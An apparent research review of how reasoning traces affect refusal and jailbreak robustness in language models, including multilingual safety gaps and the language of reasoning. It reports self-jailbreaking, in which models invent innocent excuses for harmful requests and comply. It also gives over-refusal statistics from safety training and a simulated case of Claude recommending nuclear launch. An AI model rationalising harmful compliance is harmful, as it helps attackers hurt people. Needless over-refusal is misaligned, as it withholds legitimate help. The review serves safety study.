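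This is good evidence that the excuses affect the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they cause most of the harmful answers. Self-jailbreaking appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so something else must explain the rest. The jump from under 5% to at least 60% also reflects everything that changed in training, including any general loss of refusals, not just the presence of a trace. When Mao and colleagues switched only the trace on and off in Qwen3, the effect was much smaller. However, Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which forcing reasoning models not to think made them substantially safer, which suggests that the trace contributes to harmful answers to some extent.

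Mao and colleagues found a higher share of such cases because they used a broader definition, which covered any unsafe answer that followed a trace in which the model had recognised the risk. These cases made up nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. In more than half of them, the model treated adding a warning as enough and answered anyway, without inventing an innocent purpose for the request. Innocent reinterpretations accounted for 37% to 41%, and confused logic for most of the rest.

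A small amount of safety data can prevent much of this. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 on its original 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Excuses still appeared in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers, so the extra data seems to have made the model less compliant overall without stopping it from producing innocent explanations for harmful requests.

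### Evidence that reasoning strengthens refusal

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, also switched Qwen3's thinking mode on and off, but found that the effect depended on the model's size. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) less safe, while the mid-sized models became safer, with more refusals and less harmful answers. The table shows results for some of these models with thinking on. The risk score is a language model's rating of how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 100.

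| Model | Answers without an explicit refusal | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.2% | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.2% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.6% | 20.7 |

The result for mid-sized models conflicts with Mao's finding that thinking made the 8B, 14B and 32B models less safe. The most likely explanation is that the prompts differed. WildJailbreak's test prompts are designed to get past refusals, while Gao and colleagues drew 1,128 harmful queries from public benchmarks and balanced them by topic and severity. A reasoning trace may help a model recognize the harm in a straightforward request but give it more chances to accept the cover story in a disguised one. This remains a guess, because the judges also differed and neither group tested the other's prompts.

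Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported a more general benefit in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They had two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computation on reasoning before answering. Across a variety of attacks, the success rate fell as the models reasoned for longer, often towards zero, although there were "important exceptions". The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so the gain came from the extra reasoning alone.

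Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the benefit in smaller open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, by controlling how long the models reasoned. But they also found that longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust if the intermediate reasoning was accessible. A longer trace is more likely to contain harmful material, even if the final answer is a refusal. This matters for open models because anyone who runs one can read its trace.

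These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ri and colleagues, who also varied the length of the trace. In three of their four models, more thinking tended to increase compliance, and forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point changed little. The results may differ because robustness covers more than refusal. For example, it includes sticking to the user's original task when an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document the model has to read. Extra reasoning may not help with this as much as it helps with refusing the user's own request, or the reverse may be true.

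Extra reasoning also can't make up for incorrect information given to the model. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude classified images that an attacker had altered, relying on descriptions written by a separate vision model. When the alterations fooled the vision model, giving Claude a larger reasoning budget did not improve robustness. The experiment involved images, not refusals, but extra reasoning might similarly fail to help a model that misreads a request in a low-resource language.

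### Does the trace decide the outcome?

All of this assumes that what a model writes in its trace affects what it does next. Its answer might instead already be determined once it has processed the prompt, with the reasoning written to match. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by giving four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five traces for each prompt and five final answers for each trace, then scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

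If the trace plays no part, the five answers that follow one trace should vary about as much as all 25. If it settles the matter, answers that share a trace should agree with one another, even when different traces lead to different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the average standard deviation of the scores in the two cases:

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers that share a trace |
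|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. However, the way the spread is calculated would produce some of this drop even if the trace had no effect. Suppose that 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one, by chance, is not. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Calculated separately for each of the five traces, it is 0.4 for the trace that produced the odd answer and zero for the other four, so the average is 0.08, less than half the original figure. The averages for the DeepSeek models and Qwen3 therefore exaggerate the trace's role, though GPT-OSS-20B's drop is too large for this to explain.

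Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, the Llama-based DeepSeek model produced five reasoning traces. The model refused every time the researchers sampled an answer from three of these traces, and complied fully every time with the other two. A split this consistent is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for when the outcome became fixed. For each model, they took 32 prompts for which different reasoning traces led to different outcomes, cut the traces off after each sentence, and had the model write the rest again. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. The model usually refused if that sentence described the request as coming from a person, and usually complied if it presented the request as the model's own task. The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects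 in the other DeepSeek model, which had learned from the same teacher model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They recorded each model's activations at the first token of the trace, before it had written any reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused prompt as more likely to end in refusal 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The signal was weak while the models read most of the request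 and rose sharply near the end.

Later reasoning also seemed to change little. The researchers cut traces off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement among the eight as

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The measure is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, compared with an expected 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss.

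This shows that answers from the same partial trace mostly agree with one another. It doesn't fully rule out an influence from later reasoning, because the rest of the trace could shift all eight answers in the same direction. The sentence-level results are therefore stronger evidence. Three language models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, and about three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

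A trace can therefore read as if the model is still weighing the request when the outcome is already settled. This also casts some doubt on how much self-jailbreaking matters. Yong and Bach showed that excuses shift a model's internal scores, but an excuse might often come after the outcome is settled. The two studies tested different models, and nobody has yet run Ri's before-and-after test on the excuses.

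Still, some of the deliberation does affect the answer. Among the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

### How both findings can be true

Yamaguchi's group concluded that the trace influences refusal, and Ri's group concluded that the outcome can mostly be predicted before the trace begins. These conclusions are compatible because the groups made different comparisons. Ri's group used a classifier to compare different prompts, many of which lead to the same outcome almost every time, while Yamaguchi's group compared different traces for the same prompt.

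A hypothetical model receives 100 prompts. It always refuses 40, always answers another 40, and refuses or answers the last 20 depending on its reasoning trace. A classifier that reads the model's activations before the trace begins could predict the first 80 correctly and guess half of the other 20, reaching 90% accuracy even though the trace determines the outcome for those 20. The real models seem similar, but the share of uncertain prompts varies. It is small for GPT-OSS-20B, whose scores hardly varied between traces, and larger for the DeepSeek models.

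The two groups' findings on timing are also fairly consistent. In most traces, the first sentence that settles the outcome falls within the first 20%. GPT-OSS-20B shows a more gradual pattern, but this comes from prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues had picked because the trace made a difference, so it is weak evidence of how the model typically behaves.

The end of the trace may matter too, at least in poorly aligned models. Ri and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues, who found that many such models identify a harmful prompt and keep a strong internal signal for refusal through most of the trace, but the signal drops sharply just before the answer. This finding is compatible with an early prediction if the prompts that lead to a late drop already look different at the start.

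### Training, scale and the type of request

Whether reasoning makes a model more or less likely to refuse seems to depend most on its training. GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of Ri's four models that refused more with thinking on. OpenAI had trained it to reason about its safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment. Yong and Bach's models had learned to reason only about harmless problems, and their refusals fell sharply. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other models in size, design and training data.

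But safety training doesn't affect every model the same way. Yong and Bach took their 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the full set, its attack success rate fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same data had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, raising its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowering its over-refusal rate from 44.9% to 14.8%. Training on reasoning from another source may have overwritten some of the model's existing safety reasoning.

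Reminding a model about safety while it reasons can also make it refuse more harmless requests. With one such method, the attack success rate of Olmo-3-7B-Think dropped from 70.6% to 32.5%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 21.2% to 44.9%.

Mao and colleagues had more success with a narrower approach. They kept the part of the trace that identified the risk, rewrote the part that dismissed it, and trained the model on the result. Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, with almost no loss on mathematics, science and programming tests. But their safety benchmarks contained only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the model also refused more harmless ones.

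The evidence on scale is much less consistent. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest Qwen3 model's poor result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a more capable model finds a legitimate reading of almost any request. They tested only one Qwen3 model of that size, so its training could be responsible. Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the largest DeepSeek model in their study, with 671 billion parameters, was the safest of its series. In Mao's study, thinking was most harmful in the 32B model and least harmful in the 14B model, so its effect did not change steadily with size. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking at every size they tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

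Risk depends heavily on the type of request. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate was 11.9% on AdvBench, the set of plain harmful instructions used in the early GPT-4 study, and 85.7% on WildJailbreak. Risk also varies by topic. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recognised harmful intent in questions about ethics or social safety and gave little practical help. In cybersecurity and privacy, the models often recognised the intent too, but gave the most usable answers of any category, perhaps because the same technical instructions can serve both attackers and defenders. These results all come from models that were already reasoning, so they don't show whether reasoning itself helps or hurts. Only the conflict between Mao's and Gao's results on mid-sized Qwen3 models suggests that this, too, can depend on the type of request.

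## Does switching reasoning on widen or narrow the gap between languages?

Switching reasoning on seems able to either widen or narrow the gap between languages, and there is too little evidence to say which is more common. Very few studies vary both language and reasoning. The thinking-mode experiments on Qwen3 were in English, and most multilingual benchmarks give only one result for each model and language. In the most direct comparison, the gap was much narrower in Grok models that reason than in those that don't. But English was the less safe language in both groups, so the result may not carry over to models that are safest in English.

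### Grok with and without reasoning

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the large Stanford study of MultiJail, tested two Grok models that reason before answering and two that do not. Grok was the only one of their five model families in which they listed reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately. Each of the two groups gave about 25,000 replies per language. The researchers split the results in this way for English and Bengali, Grok's least safe and safest languages overall. These are the attack success rates:

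| Grok versions | English | Bengali | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% | 16.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| With reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The odds of a harmful answer are the share of harmful answers divided by the share of all others. Without reasoning, they were 35.4 ÷ 64.6, or 0.55, in English and 18.8 ÷ 81.2, or 0.23, in Bengali. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 2.4. The odds ratio has the advantage of being equally large whether one counts harmful answers or safe ones. The simple ratio depends on which are counted. Without reasoning, English had 1.9 times as many harmful answers as Bengali, but Bengali had only 1.3 times as many safe ones as English.

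The gap is smaller with reasoning on all three measures, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which measure is used. With reasoning on, the harmful rate was 72% lower in English and 64% lower in Bengali. If the Bengali rate had also been 72% lower, it would have been 5.3% instead of 6.8%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the change of 13.4 percentage points. The replies are not independent, because each group answered every prompt 80 times in each language. But even if each prompt counted only once, the margin of error would be about 8 points. By the same calculation, the fall in the odds ratio could be due to chance.

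A bigger problem is that xAI, Grok's developer, may have given the reasoning versions different safety training, which could explain some or all of the improvement. The comparison also includes only four closely related models.

The choice of Bengali may exaggerate the narrowing. Bengali was the safest language across all Grok replies, but most of the harmful replies came from the non-reasoning models. Another language might be safer than Bengali for the reasoning models, in which case their widest gap would exceed 3.2 points. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the two English rates average 22.7% but the paper gives 22.0% for all Grok models together. A difference this small would not change the result.

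### Would reasoning help other languages as much?

Grok was least safe in English, which is probably also the language it handled best. Reasoning may have helped most in English because Grok was least safe there, or because it handled English best. Both explanations fit the Grok figures, but they lead to different predictions for a model that is safest in English.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in English and 20% in Swahili. Suppose also that reasoning lowers one rate by 72% and the other by 64%, as it appeared to do for Grok.

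| | English | Swahili | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning helps most in the less safe language | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning helps most in English | 2.8% | 7.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks in both cases because both rates fall so far. The ratio between the rates falls in one case and rises in the other. In the last row, Swahili speakers receive far fewer harmful answers than before, but their rate is now a larger multiple of the rate for English speakers.

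Reasoning may improve safety less in low-resource languages. According to *ACTR* (2026), a safe reasoning trace does not always lead to a safe answer, especially in lower-resource languages. A model could therefore reason well about a harmful request in Swahili and still give an unsafe answer.

In the invented example, reasoning makes the model safer, but in most of the English tests on Qwen3, it made the model less safe. If reasoning weakens refusals, the gap between languages could widen in percentage points simply because the harmful rate rises in every language.

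### A wider gap in a simulated nuclear crisis

One experiment suggests the opposite, although it tested a simulated decision rather than a refusal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. With English prompts, it launched in 40% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With Japanese prompts and an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 7%.

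The gap between the languages was therefore 86 points with the instruction. It must have been smaller without the instruction, because the English rate was then 40% and the Japanese rate, whatever it was, could differ from that by at most 60 points.

English was again the less safe language, but this time asking for explicit reasoning widened the gap. The instruction also specified whether to reason in English or Japanese, so the language of the reasoning may explain the result more than the reasoning itself. A model playing a military role may also behave quite differently from one that receives a harmful request from a user.

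### Thinking mode in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models with thinking mode on and off and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 covers English only. The model gave harmless replies to 98.45% of harmful requests with thinking off and 99.06% with it on.

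Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 added translations of the same prompts into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean and Russian. The shares of harmful replies, averaged over all six languages, were as follows:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.68% | 0.58% |
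| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.14% | 0.58% |

Thinking made all four models safer on average. Anthropic added Hindi in its card for Opus 4.6 and found the same pattern. Both cards give results for each language only with the two modes combined, so we cannot tell from them whether thinking changed the gap between languages.

The Opus 4.6 card's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 illustrate the problem. The model gave harmful replies to 1.55% of prompts with thinking off and 1.05% with it on. With the modes combined, the rate was 1.00% in English and averaged 1.35% in the other six languages. Both of these invented breakdowns match all four figures:

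| | English, off | English, on | Other languages, off | Other languages, on | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking helps only outside English | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.64% | 1.06% | 0.64 to 0.06 points |
| Thinking helps mainly in English | 1.50% | 0.50% | 1.56% | 1.14% | 0.06 to 0.64 points |

The gap between languages almost disappears in one case and grows about tenfold in the other. Anthropic ran every prompt in both modes, so it must have the data to tell which case is closer to the truth.

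For Opus 4.1, simple arithmetic can recover the missing figures, because the addendum gives the English results for each mode. The later card repeats the same combined English score, 98.76%, and the six languages appear to carry equal weight in its averages. With thinking off, the average harmful rate in the other five languages is therefore

(6 × 1.14% − 1.55%) ÷ 5 = 1.06%

With thinking on, the same calculation gives 0.51%. English was less safe than the average of the other languages in both modes. Thinking reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.43 percentage points but raised the ratio from 1.5 to 1.8.

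Neither change means much. The margins of error on the English figures alone are 0.46 points with thinking off and 0.36 with it on, so a change of 0.06 points is far too small to detect. Thinking also seems to have helped outside English, where the calculated harmful rate roughly halved.

Scores this close to 100% can still rule out a large gap on these prompts. Opus 4.6's highest combined harmful rate was 0.89%, in English. This is the average of the two modes, so the rate in either mode was at most 1.78%, and the limit is lower for every other language. The gap between any two of the seven languages was therefore less than 2 points, with or without thinking.

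That limit applies only to fairly direct requests in widely spoken languages. None of the seven languages Anthropic tested has as little training data as Yoruba or Chichewa, and thinking could matter most in such languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's combined harmful rate was at most 1.64% in each of the seven, but Akinode and colleagues found a rate of 58% on prompts translated into Yoruba. The two figures are not directly comparable because the prompts and judges differed.

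The effect of thinking can also depend on the prompts. Anthropic considers its standard tests saturated, with nearly perfect scores that leave little room to see differences, so it created a harder set in which harmful requests are less explicit. It ran this set only in English. On those prompts, thinking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's harmful rate from 0.95% to 1.81%, although it had lowered the rate on the standard prompts. A multilingual result on easy prompts might therefore not hold on harder ones.

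Languages differ more clearly in over-refusal. In the Opus 4.6 card, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.22% of harmless requests in English, 1.35% in Arabic and 1.49% in Hindi. Averaged over all seven languages, thinking raised Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate from 0.74% to 0.93% but lowered Opus 4.6's from 0.80% to 0.56%. Anthropic again reports language and mode separately, so Opus 4.5's extra refusals could have been mainly in Hindi and Arabic or spread evenly across languages.

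Newer models score about as well on direct requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model's harmless response rate as high and its overall performance on such safety tests as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Any remaining effect of thinking on the gap between languages would be easier to find with harder prompts and less widely spoken languages.

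### Reasoning and misunderstanding in Hausa

Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, reports that GPT-OSS-20b gave dangerous answers in Hausa. When asked about the health benefits of a local insecticide and a rat poison, the model described both as safe for people to consume. In a survey of 61 people, 98% recognised the products as toxic. The model also invented planting seasons for spaghetti.

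Inuwa-Dutse blames these failures mainly on a lack of safety training in Hausa, but also argues that step-by-step reasoning made them worse because the model used it to justify false answers. The experiment can't test that claim because Inuwa-Dutse did not ask the model the same questions in English or compare its answers with and without reasoning. The report also gives no failure rate, so it shows that such answers occur but not how often.

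The published replies suggest a simpler explanation for the worst cases, which is that the model misunderstood key words. It took the name of the insecticide to mean moringa leaves and the name of the poison to mean a locust. Moringa leaves are edible, so it had no reason to refuse a question about their benefits. More reasoning would not have helped unless it led the model to doubt its understanding of the word, and it could easily have produced a longer argument for the wrong answer.

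These failures would not show up in a normal refusal test, because the questions did not ask for harmful help. GPT-OSS models seem to do much better on harmful requests. Ri and colleagues found that, in English, GPT-OSS-20B refused more often with thinking on, and *How I Aligned Your Model* reports attack success rates of 0.1% to 2.4% for a GPT-OSS model in nine other languages, including Amharic and Bengali but not Hausa. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests reliably in a low-resource language and still give dangerous answers to innocent questions.

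### More reasoning and the gap in task success

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on ordinary tasks, rather than safety, in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. All seven did worse outside English. To see whether more reasoning would close the gap, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 at two reasoning settings, high and extra high, in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

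The table shows how many percentage points the average success rate in the other three languages was below the English rate. A negative number means the average was higher than the English rate.

| Type of task | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Search | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Ambiguity | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Adaptability | 5.5 | −0.6 |
| Average | 9.2 | 7.8 |

Adaptability accounts for all of the improvement. When it is excluded, the average gap is 10.5 points at both settings. Even the change in adaptability may be partly due to chance, because the gap for each language has a margin of error of 9 to 10 points.

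In the search tasks, extra reasoning effort helped every language by about the same amount. The success rate rose from 92.5% to 97.5% in English and from 82.7% to 87.9% on average in the other three languages. If refusal followed the same pattern, more reasoning would make a model safer in every language and leave the gap between languages almost unchanged in percentage points.

Reasoning could not have closed the whole gap. Caciolai and colleagues attributed about 35% of Claude's gap across ten languages to translation errors and 10% to mistakes by the automatic grader. If those shares held for these three languages, about 4 of the 9.2 points came from such errors rather than the model, and extra effort closed 1.4 of the remaining 5 or so. This estimate probably understates the model's share of the gap, which was largest in Turkish and Japanese.

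The experiment compares a lot of reasoning with even more, so it doesn't show what happens when reasoning is switched on. The first few steps of reasoning might help much more than the last few, or help some languages more than others. Refusal also differs from these tasks because the model only has to recognise the harm and decline, while an agent has to carry out a series of actions correctly. Reasoning might therefore do more for refusal in a weaker language than it did for task success, as long as the model understands the request.

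## Which language do models reason in?

Open reasoning models usually write their reasoning traces in English, and sometimes in Chinese, even when the question and answer are in another language. But the trace is only the part of the reasoning that people can read. A model can also work out part of a problem without writing anything, and its internal activations may lie closer to one language than to another, regardless of the trace's language. The trace, the unwritten reasoning and the activations can differ within one model, so each needs its own evidence.

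The language a model reasons in could matter for safety because a model that reasons in English about a harmful Swahili request might draw on more of its safety training. Most studies of reasoning language test mathematics rather than safety, because mathematical answers are easy to check.

### The language of the written trace

*Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the language of the reasoning trace with the language of the answer in several open models. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B reasoned in English whatever the language of the question, then switched back to the user's language to answer. Their trace and answer were in different languages in over 90% of the cases analysed. Across the models, reasoning on Japanese and Korean questions tended to be in the language of the question or in Chinese, while reasoning on Swahili and Telugu questions was consistently in English.

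Asking a model to reason in a different language often has little effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, told models to think in the language of the question and measured what share of the sentences in each reasoning trace were in that language. Qwen3-32B mostly complied in English, Chinese and Arabic. In the other twelve languages, at most 5% of its sentences were in the requested language.

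When a model doesn't reason in the requested language, it may switch to English or to another language, such as Chinese. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its much larger R1 model. When they gave it French questions and asked it to think in French, about 97% of its reasoning was in English. When they gave it Japanese questions and asked it to think in Japanese, 80% was in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. With Russian, it complied almost every time. The full R1 model also reasoned in English when asked to reason in French.

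The first words of a trace control its language much better than an instruction does. A model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so an opening in Swahili makes a Swahili continuation more likely. Researchers use this effect by writing the first few words themselves. In Tam's study, a single "Okay" was enough to start reasoning in English, and openings in other languages kept QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 model in the chosen language more than 97% of the time. Qi's group used the method to raise the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% on hard mathematics problems. But it is not completely reliable. In Zhao's study, it raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 2% to 91% in Swahili but only from 1% to 50% in French.

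### Traces that mix languages

Some traces switch language partway through. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, identified the language of each line and measured the amount of mixing as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of lines in language i. H is 0 if every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread more evenly across several. The researchers seem to have averaged the shares over many traces first. If so, a model that wrote some traces entirely in English and others entirely in French would also score high, so the measure may overstate switching within a trace.

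Language mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with the question's difficulty. For DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Training on R1's traces seems to have encouraged mixing. On a set of logic puzzles, the entropy was 0.07 for the original Llama model and 0.23 for DeepSeek's version.

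Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training usually rewards a correct final answer without restricting the language of the reasoning trace. A model can then drift towards whichever language works best. In support of this, forcing the models to reason only in Latin letters or only in Chinese characters improved accuracy significantly, sometimes more than doubling it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. The only closed model in Wang's study was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It had the highest entropy of the ten models compared on school and college subjects, with 0.84 on college mathematics. The model is now old, so this result is a weak guide to the leading closed models of late 2026.

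### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

Tam and colleagues used their opening words to make four models solve the same mathematics problems with English reasoning and with reasoning in the language of the question. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 covering topics such as algebra and geometry. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the same language |
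|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Switching from English to Swahili reasoning cost QwQ-32B 12 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B 43. In Spanish, QwQ-32B did slightly better without English, and most of the average loss came from two smaller DeepSeek models. (On toxic requests, the same switch had only small and mixed effects.)

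When the models reasoned in English, they still solved only 57% of the Swahili problems, compared with 88% of the Chinese ones. They may have misunderstood some of the Swahili questions, or Google Translate may have mistranslated them.

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) separated understanding a language from reasoning in it by adding a third condition, with both the question and the reasoning in English. If a model reasoning in English does worse on a Swahili question than on the English original, it has trouble understanding Swahili. If it does even worse when it reasons in Swahili, it also has trouble reasoning in Swahili.

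On problems from AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, larger DeepSeek models understood questions in most languages nearly as well as in English, but their understanding of Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed well behind at all four sizes tested. Reasoning in languages other than English improved less with size. When the 32B model reasoned in the language of the question instead of English, its accuracy fell by an average of 28.8 points across nine languages. Models of every size scored close to zero when reasoning in Marathi, Telugu or Swahili.

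How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the user's language depends on the difficulty of the task. When Qi and colleagues made their 32B model do this, its accuracy fell from 26% to 17% on AIME but rose slightly, from 70% to 72%, on grade-school problems. The large losses on AIME may therefore not carry over to refusal.

Another experiment by Barua's group shows how training can weaken a model's reasoning in languages other than English. The group trained two versions of a 7B Qwen model on the same English reasoning traces. One version had already received extra pretraining on English and Chinese mathematics. On French questions, this extra pretraining barely changed accuracy when the models reasoned in English (89.6% without it, 90.6% with it), but it lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 21.2% when they reasoned in French. Accuracy with Chinese reasoning also fell, from 76.2% to 39.8%,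 even though the extra data included Chinese.

### Training models to reason in other languages

Much of the performance gap between reasoning in English and in other languages may come from a lack of training data. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, translated about 500,000 English training examples, including their reasoning traces, into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language, they trained two copies of an 8B Qwen3 model on the same questions and answers, one to reason in that language and the other in English.

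The copies that reasoned in the user's language scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on average than those that reasoned in English, across tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. In Swahili, the scores were 67.0% with Swahili reasoning and 70.5% with English reasoning. A model trained only on the English data scored 38.0% on the same tests, so training on Swahili questions mattered far more than the language of the reasoning.

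Models still did better on hard problems when they reasoned in English. On AIME, reasoning in Swahili lowered scores by 12 points. The traces were translated from a model's English reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from reasoning originally written in Swahili. The training data included some safety examples, but none of the tests measured refusal.

Reinforcement learning can also change the language of the trace. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained two small DeepSeek models with this reward:

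- −1 if the format is wrong, or if any of the trace or answer is in the wrong language
- otherwise, accuracy × (1 + alignment)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Alignment ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the intermediate results match those in the model's own English reasoning. A correct answer reasoned in English scores lower than a wrong answer reasoned in the user's language. Before training, the smaller model kept to the language of the question in only 6% of its responses in the five training languages. After training, both models did so almost every time and solved more problems.

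Reasoning in the user's language gives the user a trace they can read and can also prevent translation errors. When a model reasons in English about a question in another language, it has to translate the question and can get it wrong. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* that such mistakes caused 30% of QwQ-32B's wrong answers on grade-school mathematics in high-resource languages and 77% in low-resource ones. These figures are approximate because a language model judged the causes of the errors. The same kind of error can affect safety, as it did when GPT-OSS-20B misread the Hausa name of an insecticide.

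### The language inside the model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each of its layers adds a correction to that list:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

where hⱼ is the list after layer j, and fⱼ is what the layer computes from the text so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed grid of numbers, U, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

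P(token) ∝ exp(score)

The logit lens method applies this final step to the list from a middle layer. The result is the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on three sizes of Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. They chose prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English one had noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, but the Chinese word later overtook it and became dominant in the last five layers. German, French and Russian gave similar results.

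Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no single language but is closer to English words than to words in other languages. Another possible explanation is that the model translates the prompt into English, thinks in English, and translates the result back. The logit lens can't easily distinguish between these explanations because it expresses every representation as a token. If a language-neutral representation of a flower is closest to the word "flower", the lens will show the English word.

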